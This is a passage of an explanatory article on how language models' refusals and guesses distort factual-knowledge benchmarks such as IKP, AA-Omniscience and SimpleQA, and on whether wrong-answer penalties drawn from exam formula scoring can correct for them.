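| Tier 7: correct / wrong / refused | 5 / 60 / 35% | 4 / 6 / 90% |

GPT-4o mini answered most of the tier 5 questions and got about a third of those right, so it probably stores few correct answers beyond the ones it gave. GPT-5 mini answered about a quarter and got 93% of those right. It may store many of the answers it withheld, or it may refuse mainly when it lacks the answer. A matrix of ones and zeros would hide this ambiguity because it doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers. Li has also released the models' raw replies, which a researcher could use to identify the refusals.

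### The Claude Sonnet and Opus models

The widest gap Li discusses between successive models is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 72.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 51.1%. On the size curve, these scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, which differ by a factor of about 22.

| Tier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: correct / wrong / refused | Claude Sonnet 4: correct / wrong / refused |
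|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 / 3 / 0% | 85 / 0 / 15% |
| 4 | 87 / 9 / 4% | 56 / 5 / 39% |
| 5 | 77 / 8 / 15% | 15 / 1 / 84% |
| 6 | 37 / 19 / 44% | 2 / 3 / 95% |
| 7 | 11 / 22 / 67% | 2 / 6 / 92% |

Li reports tier 5 refusal rates of 15% for the older model and 85% for the newer one, and describes the older model as "bluffing" where the newer one refuses. By his own figures, though, about 90% of the older model's additional answers in tier 5 were correct, since it gave 62 percentage points more correct answers than the newer model and only 7 points more wrong ones. "Bluffing" fits tier 7 better, where the older model gave twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

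Refusals can produce an error this large, as with Hermes 3, an open-weight model known to have 405 billion parameters. It refused 93% of the tier 5 questions, and the size curve estimates its size at 22 billion parameters, too low by a factor of 18. Some of that shortfall could come from facts lost in fine-tuning.

The same pattern appears in Anthropic's larger Opus models, here without their optional thinking mode:

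| Model | Score | Effective size | Tier 5: correct / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion | 72 / 9 / 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion | 77 / 7 / 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion | 59 / 5 / 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 41 / 4 / 55% |

The estimated size of Anthropic's model fell by more than four fifths in two releases, while refusals in tier 5 rose by 39 points and wrong answers fell slightly. Li attributes the drop in estimated size to refusal. Scoring with a penalty for wrong answers changes how these models rank.

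The counts are also consistent with Opus 4.8 having fewer facts stored and having learned to recognize the gaps, because it would then refuse more without making more errors. Sonnet 4 could likewise be smaller than its predecessor, since Anthropic has not published either model's size. Li concedes that the older model's answers make it plausible, but do not prove, that the newer one still knows the facts.

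Another of his tests further weakens the inference for the Opus models. He counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both got wrong. Models that share weights do so on 30% to 55% of such questions, and independently trained models almost never do. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had 15 such questions and agreed on none. This suggests that Anthropic retrained the model or changed its base substantially, although 15 questions are too few to settle the point. If it did, what Opus 4.6 knew is weaker evidence of what Opus 4.7 knows.

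### Guessing habits by developer

GPT-4.1, by contrast, rarely refuses. According to Li, when GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini failed to answer a question in tiers 5 to 7 correctly, they gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time. GPT-4.1's score of 77.2% corresponds to 2.2 trillion parameters, but some of that score must come from lucky guesses.

Tier 7 results suggest how much lucky guesses can raise a score. SmolLM2-360M, an open-weight model with 362 million parameters, refused no questions in this tier and scored 18%, slightly above GPT-5's 17%. It scored only 13% in the much easier tier 3. A model that small is very unlikely to have stored more of these obscure facts than GPT-5, so its tier 7 score probably comes largely from guesses, including some that earned half points for naming a researcher's field. Its overall score gives an effective size of about 2 billion parameters, roughly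 five times its actual size.

Li considers the balance between wrong answers and refusals characteristic of each developer. He puts the average hallucination rate at 11% for Anthropic's models, 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models, and 3% to 4% for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The following rates for tiers 5 to 7 combined come from his tier-by-tier results:

| Developer | A model that mostly refuses | A model that guesses more |
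|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini: 4% | GPT-4.1: 98% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 45% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 22% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 with thinking: 21% | Grok 4.20 without thinking: 100% |

Anthropic's models lean towards refusing. Models from each of the other three developers vary so much that knowing the developer helps little in correcting a given model's score. A correction should use the model's own counts of correct, wrong and refused answers, taken in the same setting as the score.

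Even published rates need checking against the counts. In his discussion, Li reports a hallucination rate of 35% for Gemini 3 Flash, but his tier results imply about 96%.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is designed to report errors and refusals separately. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous and easy ones. The tested models had no search engine or other tools.

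The prompt tells a model to say clearly if it doesn't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer." A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partially correct answer has the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the correct answer is 24.8.

What counts as "not attempted" is a matter of convention. One example in the grading instructions is a question about who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply states that the model is not aware of the answer but that it could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader must count the reply as not attempted. A recorded refusal may therefore contain the right answer, which is another reason to keep the full text.

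The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

index = 100 · (correct − incorrect) / (all questions)

This corresponds to a penalty k of 1, with a break-even confidence of 50%. The index runs from −100 to 100. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, but every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

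Jackson and colleagues also report accuracy and the hallucination rate, adding partial answers to the hallucination rate's denominator. These measures can rank models very differently, as the launch results show. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
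| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, but it knew less than Claude 4.1 Opus and refused more often. When it answered, it was right only about 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Opus.

Jackson and colleagues found that among open-weight models, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and size did not predict the index. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a higher index than some larger models. This makes sense because the index subtracts errors, and how many errors a model makes depends heavily on how readily it guesses. A score designed to show which model is safest to rely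 on is therefore a poor guide to size unless it is corrected for guessing.

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, repaired faulty ones and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The company's overall ranking of models now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components, whereas the index combined them.

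As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a Net Score (formerly called the index) of 67. The Net Score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because it divides that 12% by the 21% of questions the model did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (medium setting) and Gemini 4 Argon (high setting) have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

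LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, has the next lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Models with low hallucination rates can evidently store very different amounts of knowledge. Fable 5.2 declined or only partly answered about 9% of the questions, so refusals can cause only a small underestimate of its knowledge.

### Signs that a low score reflects refusal

The counts from a single run set rough limits on how much refusals could be lowering a model's score. If every wrong answer marks a fact the model lacks, its accuracy if it answered everything would lie between c/n and (c + r)/n, where c is the number of correct answers, r the number of refusals and n the number of questions. On IKP this range is 77.2% to 77.6% for GPT-4.1, which gives an estimated 2.2 to 2.3 trillion parameters before any correction for lucky guesses. For Claude Sonnet 4 it is 51% to 98%, or 49 billion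 to more than 40 trillion parameters, which is too wide to constrain the estimate. Many refusals and few errors make a score uninformative, but they don't show that it is too low.

The distribution of refusals across topics can help show whether a model is reluctant to answer or doesn't know the answer. If it declines most questions about living researchers but answers equally obscure questions about places, its reluctance probably concerns people or the wording of the prompt, because ignorance would be more likely to affect both kinds of question. Answers from the model's predecessor can also help if there is reason to think the two share a base model.

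The best evidence comes from running the same weights in two settings that differ in how often the model refuses. Li tested 30 models with and without thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Thinking raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, but it drastically changed the refusal rate in a few models. The arrows below show tier 5 results and run from the setting with more refusals to the one with fewer.

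| Model | Change of setting | Refused | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | thinking off | 50 → 15% | 48 → 77% | 2 → 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | thinking on | 84 → 64% | 15 → 34% | 1 → 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | thinking on | 74 → 23% | 25 → 71% | 1 → 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | thinking on | 64 → 4% | 34 → 84% | 2 → 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | thinking off | 26 → 0% | 61 → 68% | 13 → 32% |

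In the first four models, most of the refusals that disappeared became correct answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro is especially useful because its size is public, at 1.6 trillion parameters. The size curve estimates 181 billion without thinking and 2.2 trillion with it. In Grok 4.20, about three quarters of the refusals that disappeared became wrong answers, which is the pattern to expect when refusals are justified.

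When a model scores higher with thinking on, thinking might have helped it find facts as well as making it more willing to answer. This problem doesn't arise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered 77% of tier 5 questions correctly with thinking off and 48% with thinking on. So it got at least 29% of the questions right only with thinking off. With thinking on, it answered just 2% wrong, so it must have refused at least 27% of the questions in that setting and answered those same questions correctly with thinking off. Apart from a few lucky guesses, those were facts the model had stored but refused to give.

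By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 refused at least 18% of the tier 5 questions with thinking off but answered them correctly with thinking on. Refusal therefore partly explains why it scored 62 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that tier. Even with thinking on, it refused 64% of the questions, and finding out how many of the answers it knows would require asking those questions again in a way that rules out refusal.

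## What a penalty for wrong answers corrects

Testers often turn the three counts into a single score by deducting a penalty k for each wrong answer. A suitable penalty removes the credit a model gets for lucky guesses, but no penalty can credit the model for facts it knew and refused to give.

In an invented example, two models take a quiz on 1,000 obscure facts, and each has stored 600 of them. The guessing model answers every question and gets 620 right and 380 wrong, because 20 of its guesses succeed. The refusing model declines the 400 questions whose answers it hasn't stored and another 150 that it could have answered, so it gets 450 right and none wrong. A score that measured stored knowledge would be 60% for both.

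### The exam formula

Examiners dealt with lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests long before anyone tested language models. Their usual remedy, known as formula scoring or the correction for guessing, is

corrected score = R − W / (C − 1)

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. Questions left blank count as neither right nor wrong. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, traces the formula to a simple assumption: a student either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. The derivation takes three steps:

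1. A student who guesses on G questions gets G/C of them right on average, and G(C − 1)/C wrong.
2. Each wrong answer therefore comes with 1/(C − 1) lucky ones, on average.
3. W/(C − 1) estimates the number of lucky answers, and subtracting it from R leaves the number of answers the student knew.

In one of Frary's examples, a student takes a test of 50 questions with five options each, gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. Twelve wrong answers imply 15 guesses, three of them correct by luck, so the corrected score is 22. A student who guesses on every question of a 40-question test with four options per question gets 10 right and 30 wrong on average, for a corrected score of 0.

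The penalty k for a wrong answer is 1/(C − 1) points, where C is the number of options. That is a third of a point with four options, a quarter with five and a full point on a true-or-false test. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer (Los Angeles Times, 2014, *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers*).

The formula cancels luck only on average. In the 40-question example, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of about 2.7. A moderately lucky student who knows nothing could easily get 13 right, for a corrected score of 4.

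If nobody leaves a question blank, the formula doesn't change the ranking, because the number of wrong answers is the number of questions minus the number of right ones. Likewise, a penalty can reorder language models only if some refuse more than others.

### Partial knowledge and reluctance to guess

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that people either know the answer or guess blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible", since students often know enough to rule out some options.

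Frary gives the example of a student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gives five right answers and ten wrong ones on average, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points. The formula therefore leaves some credit for partial knowledge. A student who firmly believes a wrong option, by contrast, does worse than chance and loses points that a more hesitant student keeps. For these reasons Frary considers "correction for guessing" a misnomer, and he warns against reading the result as the score a student would get if guessing were impossible.

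Partial knowledge also affects when students should answer. With a penalty of 1/(C − 1), the break-even confidence is 1/C, the success rate of a blind guess, so ruling out one wrong option makes answering worthwhile. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) shows that for a rational test taker who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank.

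Early instructions nevertheless told students not to guess when unsure. According to Frary, the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored this advice would probably outscore equally able students who followed it. Most later instructions encourage guessing whenever a student can eliminate an option.

Some students still leave questions blank, out of timidity or because they wrongly believe that random guessing lowers their score on average. The evidence on how many points they lose this way is mixed. Frary summarizes a 1977 experiment in which he and Cross had students answer questions that they had previously left blank. The students did better than chance, and their gains were related to personality. In 1984, Angoff and Schrader used large samples and found no reason to think that answers to such questions would beat chance. Two years later, Albanese reanalyzed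 their data and found success rates above chance in one phase of the study.

Two experiments on gender also had different results about who loses from a penalty. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* used practice questions from SAT history exams. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. People who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in a real economics exam taken by more than 500 students in Spain. Women outperformed men on both parts, and by a wider margin on the part with a penalty. Risk aversion affected how students answered but not their overall scores.

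A model that refuses questions resembles the hesitant student but can lose far more points, because it may refuse most of the questions in a tier. Frary concludes that formula scoring generally has minimal benefits and harms for students.

Lord's 1974 bulletin nevertheless offered a better defense of the formula than the original derivation. According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a 1988 dissertation, this defense depends on students leaving blank only the questions on which they would otherwise guess completely at random. The formula then gives a more reliable measure of ability, because blanks replace random noise. Language models would have to meet a similar condition, refusing only when they have nothing to go on, and the refusing model in the example violates it 150 times.

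Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, calculated that a test scored without the formula generally correlates only slightly less well with what it is meant to predict, although making up the loss could require a noticeably longer test. Frary thinks the case for keeping the formula is strongest for very difficult tests, on which many people can't eliminate even one option, and for tests that most people don't have time to finish.

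The College Board, which runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, dropped the penalty from both. Its revised AP scoring worksheet (College Board, 2010) removed the deduction starting in May 2011. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Silver Chips (*College Board changes scoring of AP exams*) that research supported scoring with and without the penalty, and that counting only right answers made it easier to compare the difficulty of different versions of a test. The College Board (2014) announced the same change for the SAT starting in 2016, calling the new scoring simpler and more transparent. It encouraged students to answer every question.

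Budescu and Bar-Hillel had recommended this solution two decades earlier. If everyone answers every question, differences in willingness to guess no longer matter, though luck still affects scores. For a language model, this means ruling out refusals, which requires asking the questions again instead of only rescoring the replies.

### The penalty for open questions

A question about the founding year of Eliot, Maine, comes without a list of options, so there is no C to put into the exam formula. The derivation still works if g stands for the chance that a guess succeeds. Out of G guesses, gG are right and (1 − g)G are wrong, on average. Each wrong answer therefore comes with g/(1 − g) lucky ones, and the penalty that cancels them is

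k = g / (1 − g)

Setting g to 1/C gives the exam formula again. Solving for g instead gives k/(1 + k), the break-even confidence. So the penalty that corrects for lucky guesses is also the one at which a guess earns nothing on average.

| Chance that a guess succeeds | Penalty that cancels lucky answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |

In the two-model example, 20 of the guessing model's 400 guesses are correct, so g is 5% and the right penalty is 20/380, or about 0.053. Deducting this penalty for each of the 380 wrong answers lowers the score from 620 to 600, the number of facts the model has stored.

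A penalty of 1 correctly offsets lucky guesses only if half of all guesses succeed, which is a reasonable assumption for true-or-false questions but not for obscure names and dates. The first version of IKP and the main score of AA-Omniscience both used this penalty. With it, the guessing model would lose 380 points to offset 20 lucky answers.

The other 360 points reflect a preference for avoiding errors. Including this preference in a score can be sensible, since someone choosing a model for legal research may well prefer no answer to a wrong one, and the size of the penalty reflects how strong that preference is. But it does not help measure how much knowledge a model has stored. Sturb and LawrenceC describe the penalty in the first version of IKP as a way to discourage guessing, and they note that it also penalizes models that know the right answer when the answer key is wrong.

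### What happens to the two models

The table gives the scores of both models under four penalties, as a percentage of the 1,000 questions.

| Penalty k | Guessing model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.05 | 60.1% | 45.0% |
| 0.45 | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 45.0% |

As the penalty k increases, the guessing model's score falls past the correct value of 60% near k = 0.05. The refusing model has no wrong answers, so its score stays at 45% whatever the penalty. The scores meet at k = 170/380, or about 0.45. Both scores are then 15 percentage points too low, though a tester who knew that the models had equal knowledge might choose this penalty because it makes them tie. With a larger penalty, the refusing model appears to know more than the guessing one.

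If these were IKP scores without a penalty, the size curve would yield estimates of about 240 billion parameters for the guessing model and 20 billion for the refusing model. The correct score of 60% corresponds to about 180 billion. A penalty can correct the guessing model's estimate, which luck inflates by a factor of 1.3, but not the refusing model's, which refusals shrink by a factor of almost 9.

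No other way of combining the counts would fix the larger error, which comes from refusals. A third model that has stored only 450 facts and refuses the other 550 questions would have 450 right answers, no wrong ones and 550 refusals, the same counts as the refusing model. Any formula that uses only these counts must give the two models the same score, although the refusing model has stored 150 more facts.

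Giving points for refusals does not solve this problem. Frary mentions a variant of the exam formula that adds points for blanks instead of deducting them for errors. It gives each blank 1/C of a point, the average result of a blind guess, and ranks test-takers in the same order as the usual formula. With g at 5%, each refusal would earn 0.05 points, which would raise the refusing model from 450 to 477.5 points, still far short of 600. For the model to reach 600, each refusal would have to earn 150/550, or about 0.27 points. But a tester could choose that figure only by knowing how many of the refused questions the model could have answered, and that number is unknown.

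### Why one penalty does not fit every question

g depends on the question. Li estimates that a founding year could plausibly fall in any of about 500 years, so a blind guess would be right 0.2% of the time. Models can often do better, because a name or a place may suggest a period. For a recently founded Indonesian university, a model that narrows the date to 20 years has a 5% chance of guessing right.

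On questions about computer scientists, a lucky guess can earn half a point, because IKP gives that much for the right field without any supporting detail. When a lucky guess earns h points instead of 1, the penalty that cancels luck becomes h·g/(1 − g). Computer security is the field of 62 of the 345 researchers in the quiz, so a model that always named it would be right about 18% of the time, not counting the secondary fields that the judge also accepts. The penalty needed is 0.11 with half credit, and would have been 0.22 before Li required a supporting detail for full credit.

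| Type of guess | Chance of success | Penalty that cancels luck |
|---|---|---|
| Founding year, 500 equally likely years | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Founding year, narrowed to 20 years | 5% | 0.053 |
| Country of a mountain, narrowed to five | 20% | 0.25 |
| Researcher's field, always "computer security" | 18%, for half a point | 0.11 |

The narrowed ranges in the table are illustrations, but they show that a single penalty would be too harsh on some questions and too lenient on others. A tester could use a separate penalty for each type of question, much as Frary suggests for exams in which the number of options varies. The tester could estimate g by grading a model's answers against the answer keys of other questions of the same type, where any match must be a coincidence. This would underestimate g for informed guesses, such as a year from the right decade.

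The value of g also depends on the model. In tier 7, the most obscure, the tiny SmolLM2-360M earned about 0.18 points per attempt and GPT-4o mini about 0.08. If neither model knew any of the answers, the right penalties for a wrong answer would be about 0.22 and 0.08 on the same questions.

The best models score 22% to 28% in tier 7, and Li attributes part of this to lucky or partly informed guesses. Another part comes from questions that are too easy for the tier. More than a quarter of the 201 tested models answered nine of them correctly, and 64% correctly answered the one about the computer scientist Ivan Beschastnikh. Half the tier's questions are about researchers. If their mix of fields is the same as in the whole quiz, a model could earn about 4 or 5 points in this tier by giving computer security as every researcher's field.

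A large penalty makes scores on tier 7 harder to interpret. The first version of IKP used a penalty of 1 and gave nearly every model a score close to zero on that tier, which Li now considers an artifact of the scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, got 11% of the tier right and 22% wrong. A penalty of 1 turns this into −11%, which is impossible as an amount of knowledge, while a penalty of 0.05 gives about 10%.

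Lucky answers in tier 7 have a limited effect on size estimates because the tier makes up only a seventh of the overall score. If lucky guesses raised the tier 7 score by 20 percentage points, the overall score would rise by 2.9 points and the estimated size would be 1.5 times as large. The bias is even smaller if the models used to fit the size curve gained a similar amount from lucky guesses.

### SimpleQA's penalty and F-score

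*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions. One question asks for the date on which Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold. A ChatGPT-based grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the benchmark offers two ways to combine the counts of these grades.

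One option is to subtract a penalty, p, for each wrong answer. Wei and colleagues use p = 9 as an example, though they acknowledge that the choice of p is somewhat arbitrary. With that penalty, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it attempts are correct, which none of their eight models managed. A penalty of 9 would correct for luck only if 90% of guesses succeeded, which is far too high a rate for guessing the date of a Gold certification. It would give the guessing model in the example a score of −280%.

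The alternative is the F-score, the harmonic mean of a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on attempted questions. With c correct answers, w wrong ones and r refusals, it is

F = 2c / (2c + 2w + r)

A refusal adds half as much to the F-score's denominator as a wrong answer does, so it lowers the score less. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) kept the F-score as the main measure in *SimpleQA Verified*, their cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 55.6.

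The F-scores of the two models in the example are 1,240/2,000 and 900/1,450, both about 62%. This tie is a coincidence, not evidence that the F-score corrects for refusal. The third model, which has stored only 450 facts, also gets 62%, while a model that had stored 600 facts and refused exactly the other 400 questions would get 75%.

The F-score also implicitly penalizes wrong answers. Wei and colleagues, crediting Adam Kalai, point out that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. The formula implies a lower threshold. Answering a question instead of refusing adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is correct. Guessing therefore raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being correct exceeds half the current F-score, which is 15% for a model with an F-score of 30%.

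That threshold corresponds to a penalty of F/(2 − F), which is 0.18 at an F-score of 30%, 0.45 at 62% and 0.82 at 90%. The penalty at 62% matches the one at which the guessing model and the refusing model tied. A tester who uses the F-score to avoid choosing a penalty therefore still applies one, and it grows as models improve.

Results from 2024 show how much the choice can matter for real models:

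| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.2% | 28.9% |
| Wrong | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Refused | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| Score at k = 0.05 | 35.2% | 27.1% |
| Score at k = 1 | −22.6% | −7.2% |
| F-score | 38.4% | 35.0% |

GPT-4o scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the penalty is below about 0.38, and lower when it is above that. Neither ranking shows which model had stored more of the answers. Claude would have matched GPT-4o's count of correct answers if it had correctly answered 27% of the questions it refused. It was right on 44.5% of those it attempted, but the refused ones were probably harder. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the question writers kept only questions that OpenAI models got wrong in at least one of four replies.

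Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested these scores by asking five models SimpleQA questions and changing only the instructions, which encouraged more or fewer refusals. The weights stayed the same, so a measure of stored knowledge should not have changed. But from the runs with the fewest refusals to those with the most, accuracy fell by a normalized difference of 0.80 on average, and the F-score by 0.54. The paper also tested a score that deducts 0.2 points for every attempt, right or wrong, which ranks models the same way as deducting 0.25 points for each wrong answer. This score fell by 0.62 to 1.42 in four models but rose by 1.79 in Gemma 3 12B, probably because most of the answers that model stopped giving had been wrong.

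## Whether models adjust when told of the penalty

A tester can apply a penalty to answers a model has already given, or announce it in the prompt so the model can take it into account. Announcing the penalty could in principle make models with different habits refuse at the same level of confidence, which rescoring existing answers cannot do. In tests, however, models have adjusted only slightly or not at all to announced penalties, and small changes in wording have affected refusals far more than the size of the penalty.

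### Penalties applied afterwards and penalties announced

The invented 100-question quiz from the discussion of thresholds shows the difference. Suppose two models know the same amount, but one answers whenever it is more than 20% confident and the other only when it is more than 80% confident. The first gets 56 questions right and 24 wrong, and the second gets 38 right and 2 wrong. If the tester then deducts a point for each wrong answer, the first scores 32 and the second scores 36.

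If the tester instead announces this penalty and both models adjust to it, each answers only when its confidence is above the break-even point of 50%. Each then gets 50 right and 10 wrong and scores 40, so the models tie, as models with equal knowledge should. Each would get 57 right by answering everything, but the lower count would not distort a size estimate if the models used to fit the size curve had adjusted to the same announced penalty.

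A penalty applied after a model has responded cannot change which questions it answers. The penalized score measures how well the model's usual pattern of answering and declining suits someone for whom a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call the two arrangements closed and open rubrics in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They usually announce a reward for refusing instead of a penalty for errors, because they consider a reward easier to understand. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, answering has a higher expected score than refusing when the model is more than 75% confident. A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer gives the same threshold, since subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

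Moon notes that an announced threshold works only if the model is free to refuse, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and applies the threshold to that estimate.

### Commercial models

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 frontier models on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and GPQA. They allowed each model to refuse, told it the penalty for a wrong answer and instructed it to maximize its expected score. The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100, which correspond to break-even confidences of 50%, 83%, 96% and 99%.

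The models typically refused less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong averages 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1, but −9.1 at a penalty of 100, where refusing every question would earn 0. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner did no better than the others.

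Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. Even when they trained a model on prompts that stated different penalties, its refusal rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

GSM8K and GPQA mainly test reasoning, and a model may have better reason to think it can work out an answer than to think it remembers an obscure date. Newer models have also done somewhat better on factual questions. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an announced threshold. The table compares the average scores at a penalty of 1.

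| Model | Correct, scoring not mentioned | Score with the penalty applied afterwards | Score with the threshold announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when told the rule. Kalai and colleagues also found that the models refused more often as the announced threshold rose, in every comparison but one.

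The models still adjusted too little to put them on a common threshold. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which means that fewer than 75% of their attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at a penalty of 3 (−0.05) and the lowest at 9 (−1.50).

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence, though a model that didn't adjust for the threshold could also produce them. Either way, the models answered questions on which their actual chance of being right was below the announced threshold. Models released since February 2026 may respond better.

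### Wording and refusals in open models

Moon tested announced thresholds on 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters and on eight other open models with up to 32 billion. The comparison of wordings used 500 answerable questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. In Kalai and colleagues' wording, the rule told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and stated how many points abstaining would earn. Some prompts also had a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions refused.

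| Model | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | No rule, "I abstain" line | Threshold 0.5, "I abstain" line | Threshold 0.9, "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion) | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |
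| OLMo 2 (32 billion) | 6 | 40 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models refuse more. But the average refusal rate of the 12 checkpoints barely changed with the "I abstain" line, and fell by 5.5 percentage points without it. For OLMo 3, adding the rule at a threshold of 0.5 raised refusals from 12% to 80%, and raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered them to 68%. Refusals seem to depend on the mention of abstaining and very little on the threshold.

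At 93%, the average had little room to rise. But Phi-4 had plenty of room, and its refusals rose by only about 3 points.

Responses to individual questions were also inconsistent. A model with fixed beliefs that follows the rule would never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the 12 checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and OLMo 3 did it on 40%.

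Moon then kept the threshold at 0.75 and varied the wording. The table shows the average refusal rates of the 12 checkpoints and includes, for comparison, two prompts without a stated threshold.

| Instruction | Refused |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Threshold rule, with a request to keep the reply short | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Threshold rule in the original wording | 20% |
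| Answer only if more than 75% confident, since a wrong answer costs 3 points | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" below 75%, for 0.75 points | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know the answer (no threshold) | 55% |
| Threshold rule, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The prompts with a threshold all asked for the same behavior, but their refusal rates ranged from 9% to 91%. A prompt that only invited the model to say "I don't know" produced more refusals than every threshold prompt except the one with the "I abstain" line.

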